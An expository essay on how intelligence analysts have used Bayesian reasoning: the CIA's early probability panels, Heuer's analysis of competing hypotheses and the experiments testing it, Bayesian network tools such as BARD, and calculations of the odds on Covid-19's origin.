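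The evidence that analysts dislike numbers is mixed. Participants in the Vietnam project began with attitudes ranging from scepticism to "scarcely veiled hostility", but became confident in using figures. The reviewers thought this significant because people often assumed that traditional analysts could not or would not work with numbers. Schweitzer also found it relatively easy to get analysts to switch from words to probabilities. However, these were selected specialists, and the interagency panel drew on offices that wanted to take part. Their experience shows that analysts can learn to use numbers, but it is a poor guide to how many would choose to.

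The method also had not been shown to produce better forecasts, because none of the events analysts used it to watch for had happened during a trial. How much this counted against it is conjecture. Ordinary analysis had no such proof either, but it was already in use, and a new procedure that needs coordinators, weekly ratings and retraining has to be worth the extra work. Proctor's comments suggest that a sympathetic manager could value the explicit record of judgments without caring much about the formula. Heuer's later matrix method provided such a record without requiring probabilities.

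The documents give some support to the idea that the method depended on a few enthusiasts. Colby suggested the first project of the agency's political-methods staff, one office coordinated all the series, and Phillips and his former Michigan colleague Cameron Peterson both helped write the Pentagon handbook. But the dates fit this idea only loosely. Colby left the CIA in January 1976, yet the Sino-Soviet reports continued into 1977. Heuer retired in 1979, according to a note accompanying Heuer (2009), *The Evolution of Structured Analytic Techniques*, but worked for the agency as a contractor until 1995.

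The method could have faded without anyone deciding against it. Schweitzer expected most work in his office and the rest of the agency to "continue in the traditional mode", with Bayesian analysis as an occasional supplement. Such a supplement lasts only as long as someone is willing to run it. The reviewers had also warned that without expert control a method could become an end in itself. Most likely, the method's narrow range kept its use limited, and without a striking success it had little to protect it once its sponsors moved on.

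### After 1980

There are few public records of official use after the 1977 report on Sino-Soviet relations. This is only weak evidence that use stopped, because the CIA has had less time to declassify later papers and would probably have released few of them even if the reports had continued.

Research continued into the 1980s. *Improving Tactical Intelligence Analysis* (Adelman, Donnell and colleagues, 1981) describes a demonstration that Decisions and Designs delivered to the US Army in August 1981. This shows that the Pentagon was still paying the firm to work on analysts' problems, but not that analysts were calculating odds in their daily work. Westview, which published Heuer's collection, also published *Political/Military Applications of Bayesian Analysis* in 1984.

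In the foreword to Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the CIA's analysis directorate, wrote that many CIA officers were sceptical of treatises on how analysts reach their conclusions, because these tended to end by prescribing models that seemed to have "little practical value" in fast-moving work. He was writing about models in general rather than Bayes' theorem, but his remark suggests that two decades of experiments had not changed the general attitude to such methods.

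Academics have kept proposing the method. Tucker lists articles from 2010 to 2013 that make the case for it, including one on the lessons of teaching Bayesian statistics to intelligence analysts. Tucker still presents the rigorous use of Bayes' theorem as a reform, and argues that analysts who rely on experience and instinct already follow it informally and loosely. If so, analysts never stopped using Bayesian reasoning, but without stated odds it is hard to check how well they do it. Tucker hopes that AI could eventually take over some of the work, for instance by tracing reports to a common origin, much as biologists' software reconstructs the descent of species from their DNA.

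## The analysis of competing hypotheses, a method without numbers

Richards Heuer headed the CIA staff whose first major project had been the Vietnam panels, but his best-known method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), does not use odds. Analysts fill in a table with letters and count some of them. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, Heuer recommended the method for controversial questions where analysts want a record of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. Proctor had valued the Bayesian panels for much the same reason.

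### Heuer's eight steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, reproduce the instructions they gave to British analysts, which follow Heuer's steps:

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses, which should exclude one another.
2. List the significant evidence, including the absence of things one would expect if a hypothesis were true.
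3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark it consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable (NA) for each hypothesis. Double the letter if the item is particularly compelling.
4. Delete items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and add or combine hypotheses if necessary.
5. Add up the marks against each hypothesis. The one with the lowest total is tentatively the most likely.
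6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would support the conclusion or cast doubt on it.

Only marks against a hypothesis count. An I is worth one point and an II two. The British analysts learned a version in which they then adjust the points for the credibility of the evidence. High credibility raises one point to 1.4 and two points to 2.8, while low credibility lowers them to 0.7 and 1.4. The CIA's exponent rule of 1967 also discounted doubtful sources, but it could only weaken evidence, whereas high credibility in ACH strengthens it.

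Ignoring the Cs can produce odd rankings. Suppose four items strongly support one hypothesis and a fifth strongly contradicts it, which counts as two points against it. If the first four items have no bearing on a rival hypothesis and the fifth mildly contradicts it, the rival has only one point against it and ranks higher.

### What the matrix keeps from Bayes' theorem

Users of ACH still compare several hypotheses at once and look for diagnostic evidence. Deleting an item that fits every hypothesis equally well is the same as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. Users also explicitly consider what evidence is missing, for which the Vietnam panels had no formal procedure. They check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, which resembles Zlotnick's advice to repeat the calculation with different figures.

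The matrix has no place for starting odds. ACH also reduces the likelihoods to a few letters, and nobody has defined exactly what "consistent" means. It could mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, or that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence. Analysts who take it the second way let their existing beliefs influence every mark.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, quote Heuer's rule that the most likely hypothesis is "the one with the least evidence against it". His reason for ignoring support resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. Hypotheses in intelligence, though, are usually about a particular case, such as whether one country is about to attack another, and a single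 report rarely refutes them. In Bayes' theorem, support for one hypothesis and evidence against its rival are the same thing. If an item is twice as probable before an attack as during an exercise, it favours the attack by exactly as much as it counts against the exercise.

Counting marks and multiplying likelihoods can give the same ranking under certain conditions. The hypotheses must start out equally probable, and the items must be conditionally independent. Each item must be equally probable under all the hypotheses it is consistent with. Finally, every I must divide the item's likelihood by the same number, *k*, and every II must divide it by *k*². The probability of a hypothesis with a total score of S is then proportional to:

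1 ÷ *k*ˢ

If *k* is 2, a hypothesis with one point against it is four times as probable as one with three. The total is then a weight of evidence on a logarithmic scale, like the codebreakers' decibans, and the lowest total identifies the most probable hypothesis. ACH therefore approximates Bayes' theorem when these conditions roughly hold. Some researchers have rebuilt the matrix as a Bayesian network to remove these conditions.

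### When the two methods disagree

Suppose a country has massed troops on its neighbour's border, and an analyst is considering two hypotheses, an attack and an exercise. Soldiers are still going on leave, and the foreign minister has begun a long trip abroad. Each of these has a probability of 0.6 during an exercise and 0.4 before an attack, so the analyst marks both as inconsistent with an attack. The army has also moved blood supplies to field hospitals near the border. Armies sometimes do this in large exercises, so the analyst marks it as consistent with both hypotheses. But the probability of such a move is 0.5 before an attack and only 0.05 during an exercise.

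| Evidence | Attack (H1) | Exercise (H2) | Likelihood ratio, attack to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers still going on leave | I | C | 0.67 |
| Foreign minister abroad | I | C | 0.67 |
| Blood supplies near the border | C | C | 10 |
| Result | 2 points against | 0 points against | 4.4 |

ACH favours the exercise, but multiplying the likelihood ratios gives odds of about 4.4 to 1 for an attack, or a probability of 82 per cent if the two hypotheses began equally likely. Worse, an analyst following step 4 would delete the blood supplies from the matrix because they have the same mark in both columns, although they are by far the strongest evidence.

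Even if the analyst marked the blood supplies badly, as a defender could argue, the method has no mark to show that this item outweighs the others combined. If the analyst marks the supplies as inconsistent with an exercise, the exercise still wins, with one point of inconsistency to two, and an II only produces a tie.

The starting odds could change the answer again. If an attack had seemed only a tenth as probable as an exercise before these reports, the odds of an attack after them would be 4.4 to 10, a probability of 31 per cent. An exercise would then be more likely, but users of ACH would reach that conclusion only by luck.

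Small differences in marking can also reverse a ranking. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more heavily against hypothesis B, but differ in how readily they use a double letter. The first marks all three items against B as II, so B has six points to A's five and A looks more likely. The second marks two of them II and the other I, which produces a tie. The third, who is the most cautious, marks each one I, so B has three points and looks more likely.

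### What the agencies teach

A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. The US government's 2009 *Tradecraft Primer* includes ACH and calls it "highly effective" when there is a lot of data to evaluate, but cites no evidence for this. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) is a companion to the primer from the CIA's Sherman Kent School and mostly avoids repeating its material. The companion's table of contents lists "Subjective Probability" but not ACH.

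Britain's Defence Intelligence teaches a different version of the method under the same name. According to Dhami and colleagues, its 2013 manual, *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, tells analysts to ask, "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would this evidence be?" The answer is a likelihood, which analysts score from 0, for less than 10 per cent, to 4, for more than 75 per cent. They then add up the scores for each hypothesis.

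The British version counts support, but adding the scores creates the opposite problem. Suppose three items each have a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis, and a fourth has a probability of 0.01. All four have a probability of 0.6 under its rival. The first hypothesis scores 12 and the rival scores 8, at two points for each answer between 50 and 75 per cent. But under Bayes' theorem the evidence favours the rival by about 18 to 1, because the item that is nearly impossible under the first hypothesis outweighs the three good matches.

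### The case for ACH

Part of ACH's appeal is that busy analysts can learn it quickly, as the name of the British manual suggests. The analysts whom Dhami and colleagues studied took a half-day course. ACH saves less work than it seems to, because a matrix of four hypotheses and 12 items of evidence has 48 cells, and a Bayesian analyst would need 48 likelihoods. But choosing a letter is easier than choosing a percentage, and analysts can do it without a computer.

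Supporters also argue that ACH widens the set of hypotheses. An analyst who starts with a favourite may never check how well the evidence fits the others, but ACH requires filling in a column for each one. Heuer thought that more than seven hypotheses became impractical, but that limit still allows more than the two, "attack" and "no attack", in the CIA's early tests.

Finally, ACH doesn't require analysts to invent a probability for a politician's remark. This is a fair point, since Schweitzer admitted that the panels' figures were educated guesses. But the points and credibility adjustments in ACH are numbers too, and nobody derived them from data. When an analyst gives a likelihood of 0.6, other analysts can at least see what claim they are disputing.

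Many supporters care more about the written record than the totals. Houck's *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels* recommends ACH to forensic scientists as a way to make their reasoning explicit and open to challenge. A team can also use the matrix to find exactly where its members disagree, as Fisk did with the ratings of Analysts B and E in 1969. Dhami and colleagues found little evidence on whether the method helps groups.

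### Early tests of ACH

Heuer called ACH a "proven process" in 1999, but the earliest experiment its supporters cite dates from 2000. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, had compared ACH with less formal approaches and found a significant advantage. The experiment was small, and the analysts used a simplified matrix.

Later experiments concentrated on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported one of the best known, which a journal published in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. The 24 participants received evidence in stages, so that they could form an opinion before later evidence favoured a different hypothesis. The researchers measured how strongly participants' confidence in their initial hypothesis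 predicted how much they thought the later evidence supported it. Ideally the two would be unrelated, because belief in a hypothesis should not affect the likelihood ratio of new evidence.

ACH weakened the connection among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts, who already showed less bias. It did not make participants more willing to switch hypotheses. The 24 participants were split by both experience and method, so each group was very small, and some participants not assigned to use ACH already knew it.

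Other early experiments were no more conclusive. Dhami and colleagues describe one with nine groups of three students, all of whom used ACH, so there was no comparison group. Others tested 27 junior engineers, and those using ACH did not consistently do better than those using one of two techniques designed for other purposes.

Whitesmith (2019) used a realistic scenario to test the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff, and found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence affects people's conclusions. Whitesmith noted that many published studies of these biases had fewer than 50 participants, and argued that such samples are not necessarily too small to detect an effect. That is true of large effects, but a small sample could easily miss a modest one.

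### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative experiment took place inside a British intelligence organisation. Dhami and colleagues randomly divided 50 analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, into two groups. Half took their ACH course before the task and had to use the method, while the rest took the course afterwards and could work however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and what percentage of its members had each of 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, and the man had truthfully answered a question about each trait. The researchers could calculate the correct answer from these figures, assuming that the traits were conditionally independent. The evidence alone favoured the Conda tribe over the Dengo by 2.25 to 1. Since there were three Dengo for every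 two Conda, the final odds were 1.5 to 1 in favour of the Conda.

The table compares the correct probabilities with those obtained by ignoring the tribes' sizes. The last column applies ACH's scoring, counting an answer as inconsistent with a tribe if fewer than half its members would give it, and as highly inconsistent if 10 per cent or fewer would.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if sizes are ignored | Points against |
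|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% | 7 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% | 7 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% | 7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% | 9 |

An analyst who read every trait perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would rank the Acanda first, although they are the least likely. The simple ACH rule cannot distinguish between three of the tribes and ranks the second most likely tribe last.

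The real analysts had similar trouble. In the ACH group, 20 of 25 gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with 3 of the 16 analysts without ACH who ranked every tribe. Only 3 of the 25 in the ACH group used the tribes' sizes, while 13 of the 25 without ACH did. ACH has no step for such information, and learning the method may have discouraged analysts from using what they would otherwise have noticed.

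Few of them followed the method as taught. Only five relied solely on evidence against each tribe, and 19 counted evidence on both sides, which is closer to Bayes' theorem than Heuer's rule is. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. The two groups were about equally likely to pick the right tribe (9 of 25 with ACH and 8 of 24 without). Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

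ACH helped with some tasks. In the ACH group, 23 of the 25 listed all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 in the other group, and 15 checked how sensitive their conclusions were, compared with one. The ACH group's ratings of how useful each trait was also correlated much better with its real value (0.68 against 0.17). But those who judged the traits well were hardly more accurate about the tribes, because they had no sound way of combining the evidence.

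### Probabilities that add up to 177 per cent

The same analysts also stated the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, because he belonged to exactly one tribe, but the total averaged 154 per cent without ACH and 177 per cent with it. When the analysts instead gave the probabilities that he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100 per cent in both groups. People often assign more probability to a set of possibilities when they judge each one separately.

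The analysts without ACH were wrong by an average of 21 percentage points per tribe, and those with it by 26. Random answers would have been wrong by 33. Neither the difference in accuracy nor the difference in totals was statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that ACH does harm, but it is stronger evidence against a large benefit, since both differences favoured the group without it.

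The researchers then replaced each analyst's figures with the nearest set of probabilities that added up to 100 per cent, which often means subtracting the same amount from each. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, 61 per cent below the original. Averaging the figures of just three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging all 50.

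This is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have been wrong by only about 13 points, less than the typical corrected analyst. Averaging random answers also reduced the error, because it pulls them towards 25 per cent. But averaging the analysts' answers also made their ranking of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random answers did not. The analysts therefore had some information between them that their individual mistakes had obscured.

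Supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why the method should work better on harder problems. A more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied all four hypotheses. If the main benefit of ACH is helping analysts think of possibilities they would otherwise miss, this experiment could not have detected it.

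### Studies since 2020

Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on less tidy evidence by giving 227 people six cases in which the sources varied in reliability. Those who used ACH made judgments that were no more coherent, no closer to Bayes' theorem and no less conservative than the judgments of those who didn't. They were also slightly less consistent when they saw the same problem in a different form.

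In Maegherman, Ask and colleagues' *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, 191 law students read about a criminal suspect and chose six questions from a list of 24. Most chose questions that could clear the suspect, whether they had learned about ACH or only about bias in general, so there was no bias for the method to correct. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

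An unsigned evidence review, Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), describes two 2024 experiments on the matrix and confirmation bias, which the matrix is meant to reduce. In one, 161 students and staff at a British university received the same evidence either as text or in a matrix. Heuer's layout did not reduce the bias, but a matrix turned on its side did. It gave each hypothesis a row, so readers could see all the evidence about it in a single line. In the other experiment, two-thirds of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis without being told to, and only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone.

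Product on Purpose also reports a 2025 experiment by Otzipka with 222 law students and an ambiguous murder case. Again the students showed no confirmation bias, but those who used ACH became more confident in their judgments of guilt. If that happened in an intelligence agency, policymakers might put more trust in conclusions that were no more accurate.

Otzipka and Volbert tested whether ACH reduces experts' bias towards the side that hired them. They asked 159 people trained in assessing witnesses to judge an allegation of child abuse. Each participant played an expert hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those working for the defence placed more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. ACH did not significantly change this, and the gap was slightly wider among those who used it. But the comparison group was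 already following German rules that require experts to consider alternative explanations, so the experiment shows only that the matrix added little to those rules.

### Replies to the critics

In a comment on a critical review of these experiments, posted through the web annotation service Hypothesis, one reader suggested that Heuer's teaching may already have reduced confirmation bias in the profession, leaving little for ACH to improve. This could explain why experienced analysts showed less bias in Lehner's experiment. It is less likely to explain the results for the law students, who had no reason to have read Heuer. Even if the suggestion is right, it is a better argument for teaching analysts about bias than for making them fill in a matrix.

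Others still find the method useful in practice. Keatley (2025), in *Prioritizing patterns in evidence*, applied ACH to a real homicide and argued that police often have too many hypotheses and need a way to decide which to pursue. A quick ranking may be enough, provided investigators don't discard the lowest-ranked hypotheses. But one case cannot show whether the ranking was better than the detectives' own.

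The most useful test would give analysts a realistic file without a list of hypotheses and count how often each group thought of the true one. None of these experiments did that with working intelligence analysts, so the claim that ACH widens the set of hypotheses remains plausible but largely untested.

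## Bayesian networks for evidence that hangs together

A Bayesian network lets analysts record that two items of evidence are connected, which neither the ACH matrix nor the CIA's multiplication does, and it includes the connection in the calculation.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out Bayesian networks in a 1988 book, and *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes their parts. Each uncertain matter is a node in a diagram. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second, and no path of arrows may lead back to its start. Every node has a table of probabilities, with an entry for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Analysts enter what they have observed, and software recalculates the probability of every other node. Zlotnick's equation corresponds to the simplest diagram, in which the hypothesis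 points to every item of evidence and no item points to another.

### Two reports and two signs

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a country is planning to attack its neighbour. The analyst draws one arrow from the attack plan to mobilisation and another from mobilisation to troop movement towards the border, because the army rarely moves in strength without its reserves. A third arrow runs from the attack plan to an intercepted order for maps of the neighbour's territory, because planners would want them whether or not mobilisation had begun.

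| Node | Probability if the node pointing to it is true | Probability if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation (depends on the attack plan) | 80% | 20% |
| Troop movement (depends on mobilisation) | 90% | 15% |
| Intercepted order (depends on the attack plan) | 50% | 20% |

Troops might move with or without mobilisation, so the software adds the probabilities of the two cases. If the country is planning an attack, the probability of troop movement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. If not, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.30 = 2.5, the same as for the intercepted order (0.5 ÷ 0.2). Either item alone raises the probability of an attack plan from 10 to 22 per cent, and the two together raise it to 41 per cent.

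Now suppose that no order turns up, but an agent reports reservists arriving at barracks. This is as good a sign of mobilisation as troop movement is, so it has the same entries in its table and, alone, the same ratio of 2.5. Because both reports are signs of the same mobilisation, the network gives them a combined ratio of only 3.6, which raises the probability to 29 per cent, whereas multiplying their ratios would again give 41. As with the Pentagon handbook's hierarchical method, there is a limit, and no number of such reports could raise the probability above 31 per cent, which is what it would be if mobilisation were certain.

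The calculation also runs in other directions. Intercepting the order raises the probability of a mobilisation from 26 to 33 per cent before anyone has reported one, which helps the agency decide what to look for next. The diagram also reduces the number of probabilities an analyst has to supply. Four yes-or-no nodes have 16 combinations of states, so an analyst who ignored the structure would need 15 probabilities, but this network needs seven. A network of 20 such nodes, with at most two arrows into each, would need no more than 80, compared with over a million if the analyst ignored the structure.

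### When one explanation weakens another

Suppose the analyst adds a node for a military exercise, which has a 20 per cent chance of taking place that month whatever the country is planning. Mobilisation has a probability of 80 per cent if there is an exercise, an attack plan or both, and 5 per cent if there is neither. These figures agree with the earlier table, so a confirmed mobilisation still puts the probability of an attack plan at 31 per cent. If the analyst then learns that an exercise is under way, the probability falls back to 10 per cent, because mobilisation is equally likely during an exercise with or without an attack plan. If the analyst instead learns that there is no exercise, it rises to 64 per cent.

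Researchers call this pattern "explaining away", and people find it hard to work out in their heads. Nicholson and colleagues teach it with a drug test. One per cent of swimmers take banned drugs, and the test gives a false positive for 2 per cent of innocent swimmers and misses 5 per cent of guilty ones. After one positive sample, the probability that a swimmer, Sam, cheated is 32 per cent, and after a second it is 96 per cent. Then a doctor confirms that Sam was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger a positive result. The probability drops to 49 per cent, because the medicine could have caused both positives.

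The answer depends on drawing the right arrows. A government that plans to attack may stage an exercise as cover, as Egypt did in 1973. If the probability of an exercise is 40 per cent with an attack plan and 20 per cent without one, the diagram needs an arrow from the plan to the exercise. Adding that arrow raises the probability of an attack plan, given a mobilisation during an exercise, from 10 to 18 per cent. The software will calculate either figure correctly, but choosing the right diagram requires knowledge of the country.

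### From the ACH matrix to Cogent

An ACH matrix converts easily into a network. The hypotheses become the states of one node, each row of evidence becomes a node below it, and likelihoods replace the letter ratings. The analyst can then enter starting odds and draw arrows between connected rows, but must supply more numbers. With four hypotheses, a yes-or-no item needs four likelihoods, or eight if another yes-or-no item also points to it.

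Gheorghe Tecuci, David Schum and colleagues at George Mason University wanted to spare analysts these numbers. They built a series of programs that included Disciple-LTA and then Cogent, an assistant for intelligence analysts. In *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents*, Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2019) argue that evidence is always incomplete, usually inconclusive, often ambiguous and often contradictory, and comes from sources of differing credibility. They think no single system of probability copes well with all five problems. Bayes' theorem, for example, has trouble with ambiguous reports. It also measures the strength of the available evidence but not how many relevant questions remain unanswered. To account for those questions, they use "Baconian" probability, which grades a conclusion by how thoroughly people have tested it.

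In Cogent, the analyst breaks a hypothesis down into simpler ones until evidence bears directly on each. Every item of evidence gets credibility and relevance ratings, in words such as "likely" or "certain", and its force is the lower of the two. When several items favour a hypothesis, their combined force is that of the strongest, which Cogent then balances against the contrary evidence. If a conclusion requires several things to be true, it is as probable as the least probable of them.

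These rules are easy to follow, and they prevent double counting, since ten reports of one event count for no more than the strongest one. But they also keep independent evidence from adding up. In the example above, the troop movement and the intercepted order would together count for no more than one of them alone, and a long run of poker chips would count for no more than a single draw. The rule for joint conditions is also wrong when the conditions are unrelated. If two such conditions each have a 60 per cent chance, the rule gives a 60 per cent chance that both hold, but the correct figure is 36.

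A Bayesian can partly answer the complaint about unanswered questions. Before the analyst knows about the exercise, the 31 per cent could become 10 or 64, and this spread measures how much depends on finding out. In *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, Robinson (2021), who works at a British defence laboratory, suggests a similar measure for diagrams of arguments that attack one another. It values a possible new item by how much it would change the conclusion, because looking for items that make the leading hypothesis more certain would encourage confirmation bias. Neither measure covers a question that nobody has thought to put in the diagram.

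Tecuci and colleagues describe Cogent as a prototype. They tested a related program on detecting malicious software, but report no experiment on whether analysts who use Cogent reach more accurate conclusions.

### Groups that built networks together

The best test of networks came from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its CREATE programme paid four academic teams to develop software for reasoning in groups. One team, led from Monash University in Melbourne, built BARD, which combines Bayesian networks with the Delphi technique that the CIA had adapted in the 1970s. Group members explore the problem, choose the variables, draw the arrows, fill in the probabilities, try out scenarios and write a report. At each step they work alone before seeing one another's anonymous answers. A facilitator can merge the answers into one network, and a simple program drafts sentences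 explaining which evidence matters most.

IARPA planned an independent test of all four systems, but so many unpaid volunteers dropped out that it stopped early without useful data. The Monash team had expected this and ran its own experiment with paid participants, reported in *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020). The researchers randomly assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. The BARD users had only two hours of initial training. The people working alone learned pen-and-paper methods that were enough to solve every problem exactly. Over five weeks everyone worked on three problems, two of them in two parts, and markers gave points for correct probabilities and for the reasons behind them.

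| Problem | Maximum score | Average, individuals | Average, BARD teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel error, part 2 (explaining away) | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 (dependent evidence) | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The BARD teams did far better on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. IARPA had asked for only a quarter of a standard deviation at that stage. Korb and colleagues expected the advantage to grow in the second parts of the problems, which contained the harder reasoning. It grew when participants had to explain away evidence, but not when they had to combine dependent evidence, which is the task intelligence analysts might want a network for.

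The experiment compared teams of about five active members with people working alone, so some of the gain may come from teamwork. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Desai and colleagues, 2020), individuals with the software earned 48 per cent of the points, while individuals without it earned 32 per cent. The software therefore seems to help without teamwork, though less than the later experiment suggests. BARD's report template may also have raised scores by reminding users to mention things that earned points.

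Both experiments tested calculation more than judgment, because the problems stated all the necessary probabilities. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which gives the right answer if people enter the right numbers, but in intelligence work estimating those numbers is the hard part. The results also may not apply to working analysts, because most participants were recruited through a university and its social media pages, and about half dropped out.

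### What the agencies concluded about Covid-19

The origin of Covid-19 is a question for which people have to supply the numbers themselves. Either someone caught the virus from an infected animal, or it escaped through a research accident, probably at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, published their views in 2021 in its *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID 19 Origins*. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, thought an animal origin most likely, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. All agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon.

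The longer version, the Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, attributes the disagreement partly to "the lack of diagnosticity of the available information". For example, several researchers at the institute reportedly fell ill in autumn 2019 with symptoms consistent with Covid-19. The agencies gave this little weight because other illnesses cause such symptoms, and even a hospital admission would not show that a patient had the virus.

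Many of the arguments on both sides concerned the starting odds. Analysts who favoured an animal origin argued that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals, and that far more hunters, farmers and traders handle animals than laboratory workers do. Those who favoured an accident pointed to risky experiments done with inadequate safety precautions, and to the first known clusters all being in Wuhan, far from the bats that carry the virus's closest known relatives.

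In January 2025 the CIA said it considered a research-related origin more likely, also with low confidence. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard released declassified records on her last day as director of national intelligence (The Washington Times, 2026). The accompanying statement, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treats a laboratory leak as established and gives no confidence level. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reported in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* that the statement's accusations against Anthony Fauci, a former US health official, went further than the records appear to support.

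In one of the records, a 2020 assessment, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that the Wuhan institute had the capabilities and research activities that such an accident would require. That raises the prior probability of an accident, but it is not a sign that one happened. More evidence may remain secret. In *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, Kamb (2026) reported that a retired CIA officer disputes ODNI's claim that it cannot release more.

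### Public calculations

Outside government, several people have calculated odds from public evidence. One of the most explicit attempts is *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, published by the physicist Michael Weissman in October 2026. It compares an animal origin of any kind with an origin in one specific kind of research. That research resembles DEFUSE, a project the Wuhan institute and American partners proposed in 2018 to build hybrid coronaviruses and test them in human cells and modified mice. They did not get the grant, but Weissman estimates an 80 per cent chance that similar work went ahead.

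Weissman counts one known outbreak of this family of viruses from animals in 20 years, or 5 per cent a year. The yearly chance of a laboratory outbreak is the 80 per cent multiplied by a 10 per cent chance of making a highly transmissible virus and a 10 per cent chance of a leak, or slightly under 1 per cent. The odds therefore start at about 7 to 1 against a research-related origin.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, research to animal | Odds after this item |
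|---|---|---|
| First outbreak in Wuhan | 80 | 11 to 1 |
| No animal host found | 3.5 | 40 to 1 |
| Virus well adapted to humans from the start | 3 | 120 to 1 |
| Recent insertion that helps the virus enter cells | 3 | 360 to 1 |
| Pattern of sites where laboratory enzymes cut the genome | 3 | 1,100 to 1 |

Weissman tries to avoid double counting by leaving out items that overlap with others, much as Schweitzer's analysts did. He also chooses a lower ratio than a simple comparison would suggest when the evidence is hard to judge. For example, the pattern of cutting sites is rare in nature and resembles the DEFUSE plans, which could justify a ratio above 20. But a scientist who favours an animal origin has argued that the genome around those sites matches natural relatives of the virus, so Weissman uses 3.

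Critics can still dispute every row of Weissman's table. He gives only a 1 per cent chance that an animal outbreak would begin in Wuhan. But the Intelligence Community noted that trade can carry animal viruses long distances, and that the closest known relative of the first SARS virus came from a province hundreds of kilometres from the first detected outbreak. It added that finding an animal source has often taken years, and that similar insertions occur at the same place in natural coronaviruses. The agencies had no indication that the institute had worked with the virus or a close ancestor of it, and the table has no row for this.

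Suppose a sceptic changes the ratio for Wuhan to 20 and the ratio for the missing host to 1.5, and treats the insertion and the cutting sites as neutral. The sceptic also thinks an accident would have left some public trace of the virus's ancestor two times in three, so the absence of a trace has a ratio of 1/3. The odds in favour of research then fall from 1,100 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

Other public calculations favour an animal origin. The blogger Scott Alexander collected several in 2024, after a $100,000 debate that the animal-origin side won. According to Weissman, they all depend on very large likelihood ratios for the cluster of early cases at Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Market. Markets in the city sold live mammals that can catch the virus, while a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere. If a leaked virus had been equally likely to appear first at any of 1,000 crowded places, the cluster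 at this market would favour an origin there by up to 1,000 to 1.

Weissman thinks a ratio of about 15 is more realistic, because three of roughly 40 large Asian cities later had outbreaks at food markets after quiet periods. This estimate is also rough, because it measures how often a city has a market outbreak at some point, and the chance that its first noticed cluster is at a market may be much lower. On the other hand, the Intelligence Community noted that Chinese officials included a link to the market in their early definition of a case, so they were more likely to find patients with that link.

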